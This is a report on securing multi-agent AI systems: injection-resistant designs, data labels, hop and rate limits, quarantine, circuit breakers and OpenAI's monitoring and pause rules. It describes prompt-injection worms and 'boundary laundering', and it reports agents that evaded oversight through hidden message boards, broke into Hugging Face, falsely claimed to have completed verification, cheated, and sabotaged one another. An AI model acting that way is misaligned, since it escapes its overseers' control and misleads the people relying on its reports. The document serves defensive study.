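| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
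|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list through the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of an email, but not its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get a hostile file counted as an invoice |
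| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model plans | Make the quarantined model's output wrong |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that comes before the deletion |

The refund shop could use the map-reduce design. The reception agent would pass on only an order number and a choice from a fixed list, such as "broken" or "not delivered", instead of a free-text summary, so the accounts agent would never see the customer's hidden instruction. A customer could still lie about a broken kettle, and the shop would lose details that the list did not cover.

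These designs work by making agents less flexible. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that a general-purpose agent built on the language models of the time could offer reliable guarantees. Models have improved a great deal since, but in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of October 2026, 12.9% of attacks on groups of agents without CaMeL still succeeded.

### When protected agents pass messages to one another

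Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL leaves a gap in protection between the agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator used a database agent and a notification agent, all protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

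The database agent and the coordinator kept the hostile text in variables and followed their original programs. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the outside email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

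In multi-CaMeL, a parent agent sends instructions to a child agent through one channel and untrusted data through another, so the child's privileged model receives only the instructions. The data keep their labels and stay inside variables.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs on an extended version of AgentDojo with five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. If every successful attack also spread, an outbreak would need at least eight contacts per agent without CaMeL and more than 500 with separate CaMeLs. Separate CaMeLs therefore help a great deal against typical attacks, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

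Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. The design applies to hierarchies in which a parent agent gives work to its children. On an open forum like Microsoft's, agents have no parent whose instructions they can trust. The tests left out rules about private data, so they measured only whether an attack could change the agents' actions.

*SafeFlow* (2026) tracks private data by copying labels along every message between agents. The software blocks the final step of any path from a protected source to an outside recipient unless the task requires that step and the recipient is authorised. A model can point to evidence about a label but cannot remove the label by explaining why the data are safe, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing explanation.

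### Labels that spread to everything

An agent that works for long enough will probably encounter secret or untrusted data and pick up a label marking it as such. If each step has a 10% chance of adding such a label, only 12% of agents still have no label after 20 steps. Security researchers call this buildup label creep. In a network, the labels also spread from agent to agent along with the data.

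*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated label creep without language models. Five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, and an agent that received or relayed sensitive data kept a sensitive label from then on. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label. This share is only a proxy for lost usefulness, because a real system might still allow many of those calls.

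When 4 of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, this share was about 5 percentage points higher in a hub than in the ideal layout for each task, about 4 points higher in a hierarchy, and about 3 points higher in a ring. A fully connected network matched the ideal because data went straight to the agent that needed it, without labelling any agents in between.

This can be reconciled with the case for removing links, which is that the fully connected network was the worst layout for containing a worm. The ideal layout contained only the links that each task required, so an operator that knows its agents' tasks in advance can remove all other links without making label creep worse. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread of labels.

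No layout prevented label creep completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need safe ways to remove labels. One way is to limit the model to a fixed set of answers, as in FIDES. Costa and colleagues describe another way, which is to find out which inputs influenced a model's answer and generate it again from those alone, so that the new answer needs only those inputs' labels. A person can also approve exceptions, provided they are rare.

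### Signed messages and provenance records

A reliable record of where a message came from can also justify a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests this for technical documentation or code changes that a known maintainer has signed. The sender's software computes a digital signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

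Signatures would help against impersonation. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posed as the owner of the agent Ash and got it to send a false warning to its whole contact list. If Ash had accepted instructions only with its owner's signature, the impostor would have needed the owner's key.

A valid signature does not show that a message is true or that its sender is uncompromised. In Microsoft's test, a real, trusted agent posted the false accusation, so its signature would have been valid. All six agents in the relay attack could have signed the worm as they passed it on. The fake auditors had registered normally and could have had valid keys.

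A signature also does not show that the sender had the authority to give an instruction. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent treated another's "GO" as permission to continue. A signature would have identified the agent that wrote the message, but that agent had no authority to approve anything. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, therefore groups identity checks with checks of provenance, intent and scope (what the sender may ask for).

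A provenance record covers the whole path of a message. The software numbers each message and records which earlier messages the agent had read before writing it. An investigator can follow a suspicious request backwards even if every agent along the way reworded it. Microsoft Research recommends such records, along with tools that trace activity across agents.

The software has to write the record, because agents' own accounts are unreliable. In the fake audit, one agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs showed no sign of it. The record has gaps wherever agents communicate outside the channels it covers. OpenAI's agents left messages in folder names on an internal service. If the software had labelled everything from that service as trusted, it would have labelled the agents' messages as trusted too.

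### Training agents to distrust one another

Developers can also train a model to be more cautious about what other agents tell it. Microsoft Research proposes training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input, to stay sceptical when many agents repeat a claim, and to refuse instructions that conflict with the principal's intent. OpenAI lists four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the July incident, one of which is that agents adopted one another's goals. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that OpenAI will use new training environments to teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

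This training must preserve useful cooperation. OpenAI also trains agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised communication began when models applied lessons from their teamwork training to other situations. A model therefore has to learn which channels its developer has approved as well as how to cooperate.

Training is also weaker protection than a fixed rule because it only changes the probability that an agent obeys a hostile message. Suppose a trained model obeys one hostile message in 200. An attacker who sends 500 independent variations has a 92% chance that at least one works. A rule that forbids sending wallet data to outsiders blocks the transfer all 500 times, if the labels are correct and the software has no flaw.

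A low chance of infection per contact may be enough to stop an outbreak. If each agent has 16 contacts and the worm has a 1 in 200 chance of infecting each one, an infected agent infects an average of 0.08 others (R = 0.08). But this assumes that the chance stays the same at each hop. An attacker who finds wording that works on one agent can probably reuse it on others that run on the same model, and R could then rise well above 1. The automated search in *Share-Borne AI Virus* showed that finding such wording can take little effort.

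Fixed rules also have a weakness, because they depend on correct labels. If an operator labels a hostile source as trusted, an attacker can exploit the mistake every time. Training can still help then, and it works on platforms where nobody has labelled the data. The two approaches therefore complement each other, but an operator should not rely on training alone to protect money or private data.

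### False claims from trusted agents

Labels and signatures offer little protection when a trusted agent makes a mistake, as when the manufacturer's forecasting agent misread a bar chart. The chart came from inside the company, the agent was genuine, and no attacker had altered the message, so the software would correctly label the number as trusted. The procurement agent could then order ten times too much material without breaking a rule.

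The same applies to the cheating that spread through shared code in Vaid's teams. An operator could label all teammates' work as untrusted, but then agents could not use it to choose their next step, which would defeat the purpose of sharing it.

Training agents to be sceptical might help in these cases, because a model can detect an implausible number even from a trusted source. The procurement agent could also open the original chart or compare the forecast with last month's orders. Asking a second agent is less useful if that agent got the number from the first.

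## Slowing spread and stopping agents automatically

The defences described so far keep hostile messages away from agents or prevent agents from acting on them. Some will fail, and the operator then needs either more time to respond or an automatic response. Hop limits, rate limits and spending caps restrict how far and how fast trouble can spread, while quarantine and circuit breakers stop agents without waiting for a person. The operator has to choose a threshold for each that limits harm but leaves room for ordinary work.

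### Hop limits

Under a hop limit, every message carries a counter. When an agent writes to another agent because of a message it received, the software adds one to the counter and blocks any message whose counter exceeds the limit. With a reproduction number (R) of 2 and a limit of three hops, an outbreak ends at 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 agents, however slowly the security team reacts. Microsoft's relay worm would have stopped after reaching four of the six agents in the test.

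An operator can choose the limit by counting the hops in completed tasks. A refund takes two hops, from the reception agent to the accounts agent and then to the payments agent. If a question and its answer sometimes add two more, a limit of four lets nearly all refunds through.

A hop limit restricts how many times a message can be passed along, but not how many agents receive it at each step. If each affected agent affects ten others, three hops reach 1,111 agents, including the first. The hop count also has to be kept when instructions are stored. The OpenClaw worm saved its instructions in a file and passed them on after a restart. Software that treated those later messages as new would start counting again from zero.

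### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many messages an agent may send in a given time. With R at 2 and five minutes per hop, an outbreak affects 8,191 agents in an hour. If a rate limit stretches each hop to 15 minutes, the outbreak affects only 31 agents in the first hour. It still reaches 8,191 after three hours, so the limit delays the spread by two hours but doesn't stop it.

It can end the outbreak if the operator also repairs affected agents quickly. In that case,

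R = new contacts per hour × chance of infection × hours until repair

If an infected agent makes four new contacts per hour, has a 50% chance of infecting each one, and is repaired after 90 minutes, R is 3. A limit of one new contact per hour lowers R to 0.75. Limiting new contacts interferes less with ordinary work than limiting all messages, because agents like those in the refund shop mostly write to the same few partners. The operator can set the limit slightly above the highest number of new contacts recorded in any past hour.

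Rate limits don't stop attacks that need little traffic. In Microsoft's tests, an intermediary obtained a medical schedule within five messages. The three fake auditors each wrote to the victim from a separate account, so per-account limits would not have stopped them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a small charge for each interaction between agents. At £0.001 per message, a refund that took three messages would cost 0.3p, while an agent that sent 30 requests per second would pay £108 an hour. However, a charge deters only those who pay it, and the victims' principals would have paid it for the relay worm's messages, just as they paid for its calls to language models.

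### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the tokens, tool calls or money that an agent can use in a period. An operator can set it as a multiple of normal use. If the shop usually pays out £800 an hour in refunds, the operator might set a cap of £1,200 an hour. If it then took 90 minutes to stop the refunds, the shop would lose at most about £1,800, even if every refund in that time was false.

Caps do little to prevent harm that uses few tokens. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that answered each other for nine days used under 7,000 tokens a day. Few operators would set a cap low enough to stop them, but a hop limit would have ended the exchange within minutes.

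A smaller budget can also prevent agents from misbehaving. OpenAI found that agents in its July tests were more likely to join the message board when it allowed them more reasoning tokens. It had set some budgets far above those in its commercial products to measure the most its models could do, so lower caps would have made the tests less informative.

### Quarantine

Quarantine cuts a suspicious agent off from the others while the rest of the system keeps running. If the operator isolates a share q of affected agents before they pass the message on, R falls to R × (1 − q). An outbreak with an R of 2 then ends if q is above 50%. For the most easily infected model in the OpenClaw tests, with an R of 4.2, q must be above 76%.

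Quarantine can work with a fairly sensitive detector because each mistake isolates only one agent. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of 1,000 agents every hour and a person releases each of them an hour later, about ten healthy agents are out of action at any time. The disruption is much greater if one of them is a coordinator, since all its workers have to wait.

A detector that looks only for harmful commands will miss agents that refuse the command but still forward the worm. A quarantine also has to include the files agents have written, because isolating the agents leaves those files in place. In July, some of OpenAI's agents used keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage.

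### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes several levels of response. A sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking over a shared resource, might at first trigger higher charges or rate limits for the agents involved. At the highest level, the system would pause all non-essential activity and resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The paper does not test these breakers or suggest threshold values.

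An operator can base the threshold on normal variation, as with monitoring alerts, or set tripwires for events that should never happen. A tripwire might be a fake password that no agent has a legitimate reason to use, so a single use is enough to trigger a halt. Tripwires produce few false alarms but miss every attack that doesn't touch them. OpenAI is adding them to its research systems.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

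The best-measured example of an automatic halt comes from the US financial markets. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the two market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

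CME, the exchange that runs this market, had a safeguard that paused trading if a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent, outside the current range. The safeguard now stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction. Prices stabilised, soon began to rise and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08.

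The pause did not stop the original seller, whose program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This supports CME Group's (2010) explanation that the pause worked by giving other traders time to place orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a regulators' advisory committee also thought it had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. The pause's exact contribution is unknown because nobody can rerun the day without it.

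Other markets fared worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate on behalf of CME that its exchanges did not have to cancel any.

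### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Agents may create similar feedback loops in ordinary commerce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a shop that cuts a price slightly, causing many customers' agents to switch to it at once. The shop's reaction then becomes a new signal for all of those agents.

A falling price attracts buyers, however, and the pause gave them time to act. Nothing similar counteracts an agent worm, so if a network of infected agents stops for five seconds, the outbreak resumes when they restart. The pause has to last until someone has removed the hostile messages and repaired the agents.

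CME also had one clear number to watch and one place to intervene, since all E-mini trades pass through its platform. Agents can communicate through messages, files and websites, and no single figure measures the harm they do. Within days of OpenAI closing its agents' first message board, the agents had found another place to write.

Finally, exchanges could cancel the worst trades. An agent that has disclosed its principal's medical schedule cannot take it back.

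### Four hundred trading agents and one fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests halts on simulated agents. The researchers recorded how three language models traded a shareholding in different situations, then had hundreds of simulated agents make the same decisions in a market for a single stock. Each agent held about $30,000 of the stock and made a new decision every four minutes.

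The table shows the average deepest fall in price in three scenarios with 400 agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one, an attacker published a fake headline. In another, a large investor sold shares over ten minutes. In the last, a faster sale caused a crash about as deep as the one in 2010.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
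| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| The pause that US exchanges now use | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Limits that halt an agent after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Ten-minute freeze on agents' new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in the 300 runs with the fake headline, which covered all three models. The pause is triggered by how far the price moves from its average over the past five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. A breaker that compares activity with a recent average can miss harm that builds up gradually.

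The freeze on new orders started when the price fell by more than three times its normal one-minute standard deviation within a minute. On calm days, it still halted the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour, for a total of about six minutes, and agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.4 times, for about 24 minutes. A threshold of five standard deviations reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 halts an hour. Together with the loss limits, this looser threshold still kept each price fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

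The freeze ran without calling a language model. Faster models would not have replaced it, because agents that made decisions every minute deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9%. Yet none of the 15 published trading-agent designs the researchers reviewed described a way to halt trading without waiting for a model's answer.

Spreading decisions out over time helped somewhat. When each agent had its own decision interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in 13% of runs instead of all of them, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%.

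An automatic response can also cause the damage it is meant to prevent. In a simulation of one thinly traded share, the researchers replaced the loss limit with a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Although the simulation covered only one share, the mechanism is general. A rule that makes an agent act adds to the feedback loop instead of removing the agent from it, as a halt would.

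### OpenAI's rules for alerts and pauses

Companies that develop AI face the same choice between waiting for a person and halting at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules that the company introduced in August after the attack on Hugging Face. Its monitoring works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
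2. If they find something suspicious, AI investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Later investigators use more computing power than earlier ones.
3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system has identified a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

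Running the lightest check on everything and the heaviest on very little saves computing power, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring still uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. The monitoring rules cover all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In October, METR estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger was eligible for monitoring, according to the broadcaster CNA.

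The most important change is that staff must pause a test if they are unsure whether a serious alert is false. On 27 June, responders confirmed that agents were using a shared service as a route into OpenAI's network, but they let the test continue. Under the new rules, they could not have called that alert false, so they would have had to pause the test if the system had classed the alert as serious enough. On 19 July, they took about five and a half hours to go from the alert to the first shutdowns, and the new rules would have limited this to 30 minutes.

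OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left ample time for a pause. But OpenAI tested the system against an incident it already understood, and it has not published how many false alarms the same settings produce. The investigators also rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others finding that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI told the magazine it designs its training to reduce this risk.

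Even if staff meet both deadlines, an hour can pass between when the system first detects suspicious activity and the pause. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take 163 actions in that time. An hour's delay is short enough to interrupt an attack that develops over days, but Microsoft's relay worm would have finished spreading before the first alert was due.

### Who may stop the agents

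How quickly agents can be halted depends on how quickly a person or program with the authority to halt them acts. OpenAI lets the staff it pages end an experiment themselves, and it plans to define who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also building a tool that can halt all evaluations of a certain type at once, and another that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. The automatic tool matters most at weekends, when several of the summer's alerts arrived.

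*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks had no off-switch for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures. In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must already be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

It makes sense to let many people stop a system but only a few restart it, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. When OpenAI restarted its security tests in July, the leaders of the response did not yet know about the agents' message board.

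### False alarms and deliberate ones

A pause is worthwhile if

chance that the alarm is real × harm avoided > cost of the pause

Suppose that an hour without refunds costs the shop £200 in complaints and extra work, while an attack would cost it £4,000. The shop should pause refunds whenever the chance of a real attack is above 5%, so up to 19 out of 20 pauses could be false alarms. Under OpenAI's rule, an even lower chance is enough to act, which is reasonable when the possible harm is a break-in at another company.

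If one alarm can stop the whole system, even rare false alarms will stop it often. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of triggering a false alarm, at least one will do so in 63% of hours. Alarms about a single agent should therefore halt only that agent, and a wider halt should require signs of trouble from several parts of the system.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. Someone who knows that the shop suspends refunds after 44 in an hour could submit enough false complaints to stop refunds on the busiest day of the year. *From Shield to Target* (2026) examines a related weakness in the many systems where one safety model checks all the messages between agents. An attacker who makes that model reason for much longer than usual slows down every agent that depends on it.

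Letting agents report one another would create a similar risk. In Microsoft's test, a false accusation against one agent drew in dozens of others. If agents had been able to quarantine it by vote, the attacker could have removed it without sending it a message. Operators can reduce this risk by basing halts on records that agents cannot write to, such as a bank's transfer records.

### Work left half done

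A halt may interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. Suppose the payments agent has sent £40 for a broken kettle but has not yet recorded the refund. After the restart, it finds the claim still marked unpaid and sends another £40. To prevent this, the shop can give each refund a unique number and have the bank reject any number it has already processed. The shop can also let an agent finish its current step before halting, although this gives a hostile agent one more action.

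CME's pause avoided this problem because it stopped trades between orders, so no trade was left incomplete. The reopening auction then gathered all waiting orders and set a single price for them. Networks of agents usually have no equivalent of this auction. If the operator restarts them with old messages still waiting, a worm among those messages resumes spreading.

Some services also have no safe way to stop. An agent that balances an electricity grid may do more damage by stopping than by continuing for ten minutes. Operators need to decide in advance which activities are essential and what simpler system or person will take over when an agent stops.

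Restarting can take much longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work. A significant number of projects were still paused in mid-August, about four weeks later.

### Harm that no halt can undo

A circuit breaker reacts to something that has already happened. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that this makes it useless against a single irreversible action. They prove that, in their model, no policy of monitoring and intervention changes the probability of such an action. Only measures taken beforehand do, such as removing the agents' ability to take it.

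The proof assumes that a review cannot intercept the action before it takes effect. The conclusion no longer applies if an operator can hold an action until someone has checked it. OpenAI offers customers of its coding agent a similar check: a second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in a sample of records from the Hugging Face attack. Briefly holding payments and data transfers may therefore prevent more harm than quickly stopping agents after the first one goes through.

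### The case for automated defence

Some people at OpenAI think security teams will have to automate much more than shutting agents down. Michael Dalton, a member of the company's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference in August that fully automated attacks require "fully automated defense", and that the industry is "not there" yet (Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board*). The volume of evidence to be searched after the attack supports this view. OpenAI used AI to help search more than 7 billion log entries, SC Media reported, and no human team could have read that many.

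OpenAI's president, Brockman, is more cautious about automating decisions. He writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI now performs the first review of almost all the company's security alerts. OpenAI increasingly connects these reviews to limited automatic responses, but people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact. Both men work for a company that sells AI for security, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond their opinions.

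In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) also see advantages in using agents for defense. They cite a worldwide shortage of almost four million security workers, and describe agents that can connect signals from different systems and start to contain an attack almost immediately. But they warn that false information in these agents' memory can mislead them, and that their decisions become harder to audit as they gain independence.

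A defending agent needs powerful access, such as the ability to close accounts and disconnect servers. It also has to read text written by attackers, which appears in the logs and messages it examines. If that text misleads the agent, the attacker gains control of the defences. A defending agent can also make things worse when there is no attacker. Anthropic's three coding agents mistook one another's ordinary work for obstruction and responded with sabotage. A defending agent that made the same mistake could disconnect healthy services, and other defending agents might then treat the disconnections as further signs of attack. The simulated rule that sold shares after a loss failed in much the same way.

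Keeping a person in charge of every response is no solution either. *Distributional AGI Safety* points out that agents can produce more requests than people can review, and a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. It is more practical to divide decisions by how much damage a mistake would do:

| Response | Result of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one message for ten minutes | A short delay | A fixed rule |
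| Quarantine one agent | Its tasks wait | A fixed rule or a monitoring model, and a person reviews the case afterwards |
| Pause a large group of agents | Many tasks stop, some of them half done | A person, or an automatic rule if nobody answers in time |
| Delete data or rebuild a server | Permanent loss of work or evidence | A person |

This division gives automation the most freedom where speed matters most, since a worm's early spread depends on single messages and agents. It also limits what a misled defending agent can do. The isolation that restrains attackers also restrains defending agents, because agents can do only what their access allows. Dalton made the same point about access at Black Hat, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

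There is little published evidence on how often defending agents make mistakes in real incidents, so operators have to measure this themselves. Brockman advises them to start by having an agent review alerts that staff have already resolved, without letting it change anything. They can then let it sort live alerts, and later close narrowly defined kinds of false alarm. In the first step, operators can compare the agent's answers with the staff's decisions to measure its error rate before it can do any damage. But few organisations have past alerts from an attack by a group of agents, so the test would provide little evidence about the incidents in which speed matters most.

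## Agents that belong to different organisations

An operator can restrict connections, label data and halt agents only within its own systems. Suppose the refund shop's customers start sending their own agents to claim refunds, and its suppliers use agents to take orders. The shop can block those agents, but it can't repair them, switch them off or see what they have read. If one of them carries a hostile message, the message may keep spreading among companies that the shop has never dealt with.

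### Three levels of shared rules

In August 2026, the Gradient Institute published a framework for analysing such networks, which it wrote for the Australian government. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments by the rules that bind any two agents in them:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as in the original refund shop.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or which a marketplace sets. Each still controls only its own agents.
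- **Open environments:** agents meet on the public internet without common rules. An agent may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, or even whether it is dealing with an agent.

International air travel works like federated governance. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but common rules make such flights routine.

A company can leave the first level without noticing. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer uses their own agent to contact it, the network includes an agent that the company doesn't control.

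Few companies had gone much further by mid-2026. Those the Gradient Institute consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, even internally, and gave only narrow jobs to agents that dealt with outsiders. Agents from the company Pactum, for example, negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators. Much of the framework therefore concerns failures that could happen rather than ones that companies have reported.

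### New risks at the boundary

The Gradient Institute derives these risks from the conditions of a deployment. The main ones are:

| Condition | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Companies use the same word differently | Two agents agree on a "deadline", but one means dispatch and the other means delivery |
| Neither company can see the other's records | Investigators cannot trace a failure past the boundary |
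| Neither company can reverse an action alone | An agent makes a deal or reveals data, and its principal cannot undo it |
| Agents share a limited resource | Each takes what its task needs, and together they exhaust it |
| Agents have conflicting goals | They bargain dishonestly, or competing sellers keep prices high |
| Nobody has authority over all the agents | One party poses as many, or copies of an agent keep running after their owner thinks they have stopped |

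The evidence for these risks varies. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in areas with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. Those algorithms did not use language models, but the result comes from a real market. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts at prompt injection in 72 hours but did not count how many succeeded.

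Moltbook also shows why the number of agents that support a claim is weak evidence for it. It had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

In open environments, a hostile instruction can spread between agents that never exchange messages. If an attacker alters a popular tool, such as a market data feed, the instruction can reach every agent that uses it, at dozens of unrelated companies. An operator that estimates R only from its agents' conversations would miss contacts through shared tools.

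### Who can apply which control

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists possible controls together with the party that can apply each one. Under federated governance, the work divides roughly as follows:

| Party | To prevent a failure | To respond to one |
|---|---|---|
| Each organisation | Limit its agents' access, filter incoming text and require approval for large commitments | Stop its own agents and search its own records |
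| All organisations, by agreement | Define important terms, set rules of conduct and test their agents together | Follow a joint response plan and settle disputes |
| Operator of the shared platform | Enforce message formats, verify identities and keep agents on monitored channels | Trace messages between companies, and slow or pause activity |

An open environment has no such agreement or platform operator. The Gradient Institute advises organisations to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile, and describes two ways to operate. An organisation can give its agent a narrow job with few possible actions, such as answering questions about a product catalogue, or it can deploy a general-purpose agent that deals with others through shared systems based on voluntary standards. Companies can do the first today, but most of the systems needed for the second don't exist yet.

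The framework contains no measurements of how well its controls work, and earlier experiments cast doubt on at least one of them, which is rewording messages between agents to disrupt an infection. Rewording weakened the OpenClaw worm when agents sent it directly, but in the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack's goal often survived the rewording. Labels that follow the data are a safer choice, provided that every company preserves them.

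### A purchase above the limit

In one of the framework's examples, an agent exceeds its spending limit without any attack. A company lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Meanwhile, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

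The seller may already have set aside stock or shipped the goods, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. If both agents belonged to one company, the manager could cancel the order.

Suppose the price was $16,000. Several controls could have helped:

1. The buyer's agent could check its limit again just before committing. It would find the new figure and stop. This is the simplest solution, and it needs no help from the seller.
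2. The buyer could require a person to approve every purchase above $5,000. The manager would probably reject this one, but would also have to review many harmless purchases.
3. The marketplace could make both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format. Both would confirm $16,000, so this helps only if the buyer's software compares the figure with the current limit.
4. The marketplace could allow a day for cancellation. A manager who reviews purchases every morning would then have time to cancel, but an hour would usually be too short.

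To settle the dispute, the marketplace needs both the buyer's record of when the limit changed and its own record of when the deal closed. A digital signature would not help, because the agent did agree to the deal.

A cancellation period works here because hardware takes time to ship. If the agent had sent the seller confidential customer records, cancelling the deal would not have undone the disclosure.

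### Identifiers for agents

Several of these controls require each company to know whose agent it is dealing with. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents for this and other purposes. They compare their approach to road safety, where driver training improves individual drivers, but traffic lights and speed cameras affect everyone on the road. Their proposals for identity have three parts:

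- **Identity binding** links an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it, as a number plate links a car to its owner.
- **Certification** lets someone vouch for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data.
- **An agent ID** identifies one running copy of an agent, and can carry its certificates and the link to its owner.

Each copy of an agent needs its own ID because two copies can have different owners, memories and tools. If an agent creates new agents to share a task, investigators can also use the new agents' IDs to trace them back to the original. Existing logins do not provide this link, since each usually works for only one service.

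Identity binding would have exposed the three fake auditors in Microsoft's test as one person, but it would have done little to stop the relay worm, because every agent that forwarded it was genuine.

In the Hugging Face attack, an ID could have led the company to OpenAI several days earlier, but agents that used stolen logins and someone else's sandbox might not have shown a valid one. IDs are therefore most useful when an agent goes wrong while openly working for its owner.

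Certificates can also create false confidence. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

Withdrawing an ID is also hard. Those who might check it may not learn that it is no longer valid unless one central service stays in contact with all of them. Short expiry dates limit this problem, but agents that run for months then have to keep renewing their IDs.

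### Closing a channel and undoing an action

Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which give agents a separate entrance to an online service. If a worm spread, the refund shop could close its agent channel while people continued to use the website.

Such channels could help even if only some agents used them. Suppose they carry 60% of the contacts through which a worm spreads, and R is 2. If every provider closed its channel, R would fall to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. This would work only if the providers acted within minutes and the worm did not switch to other routes.

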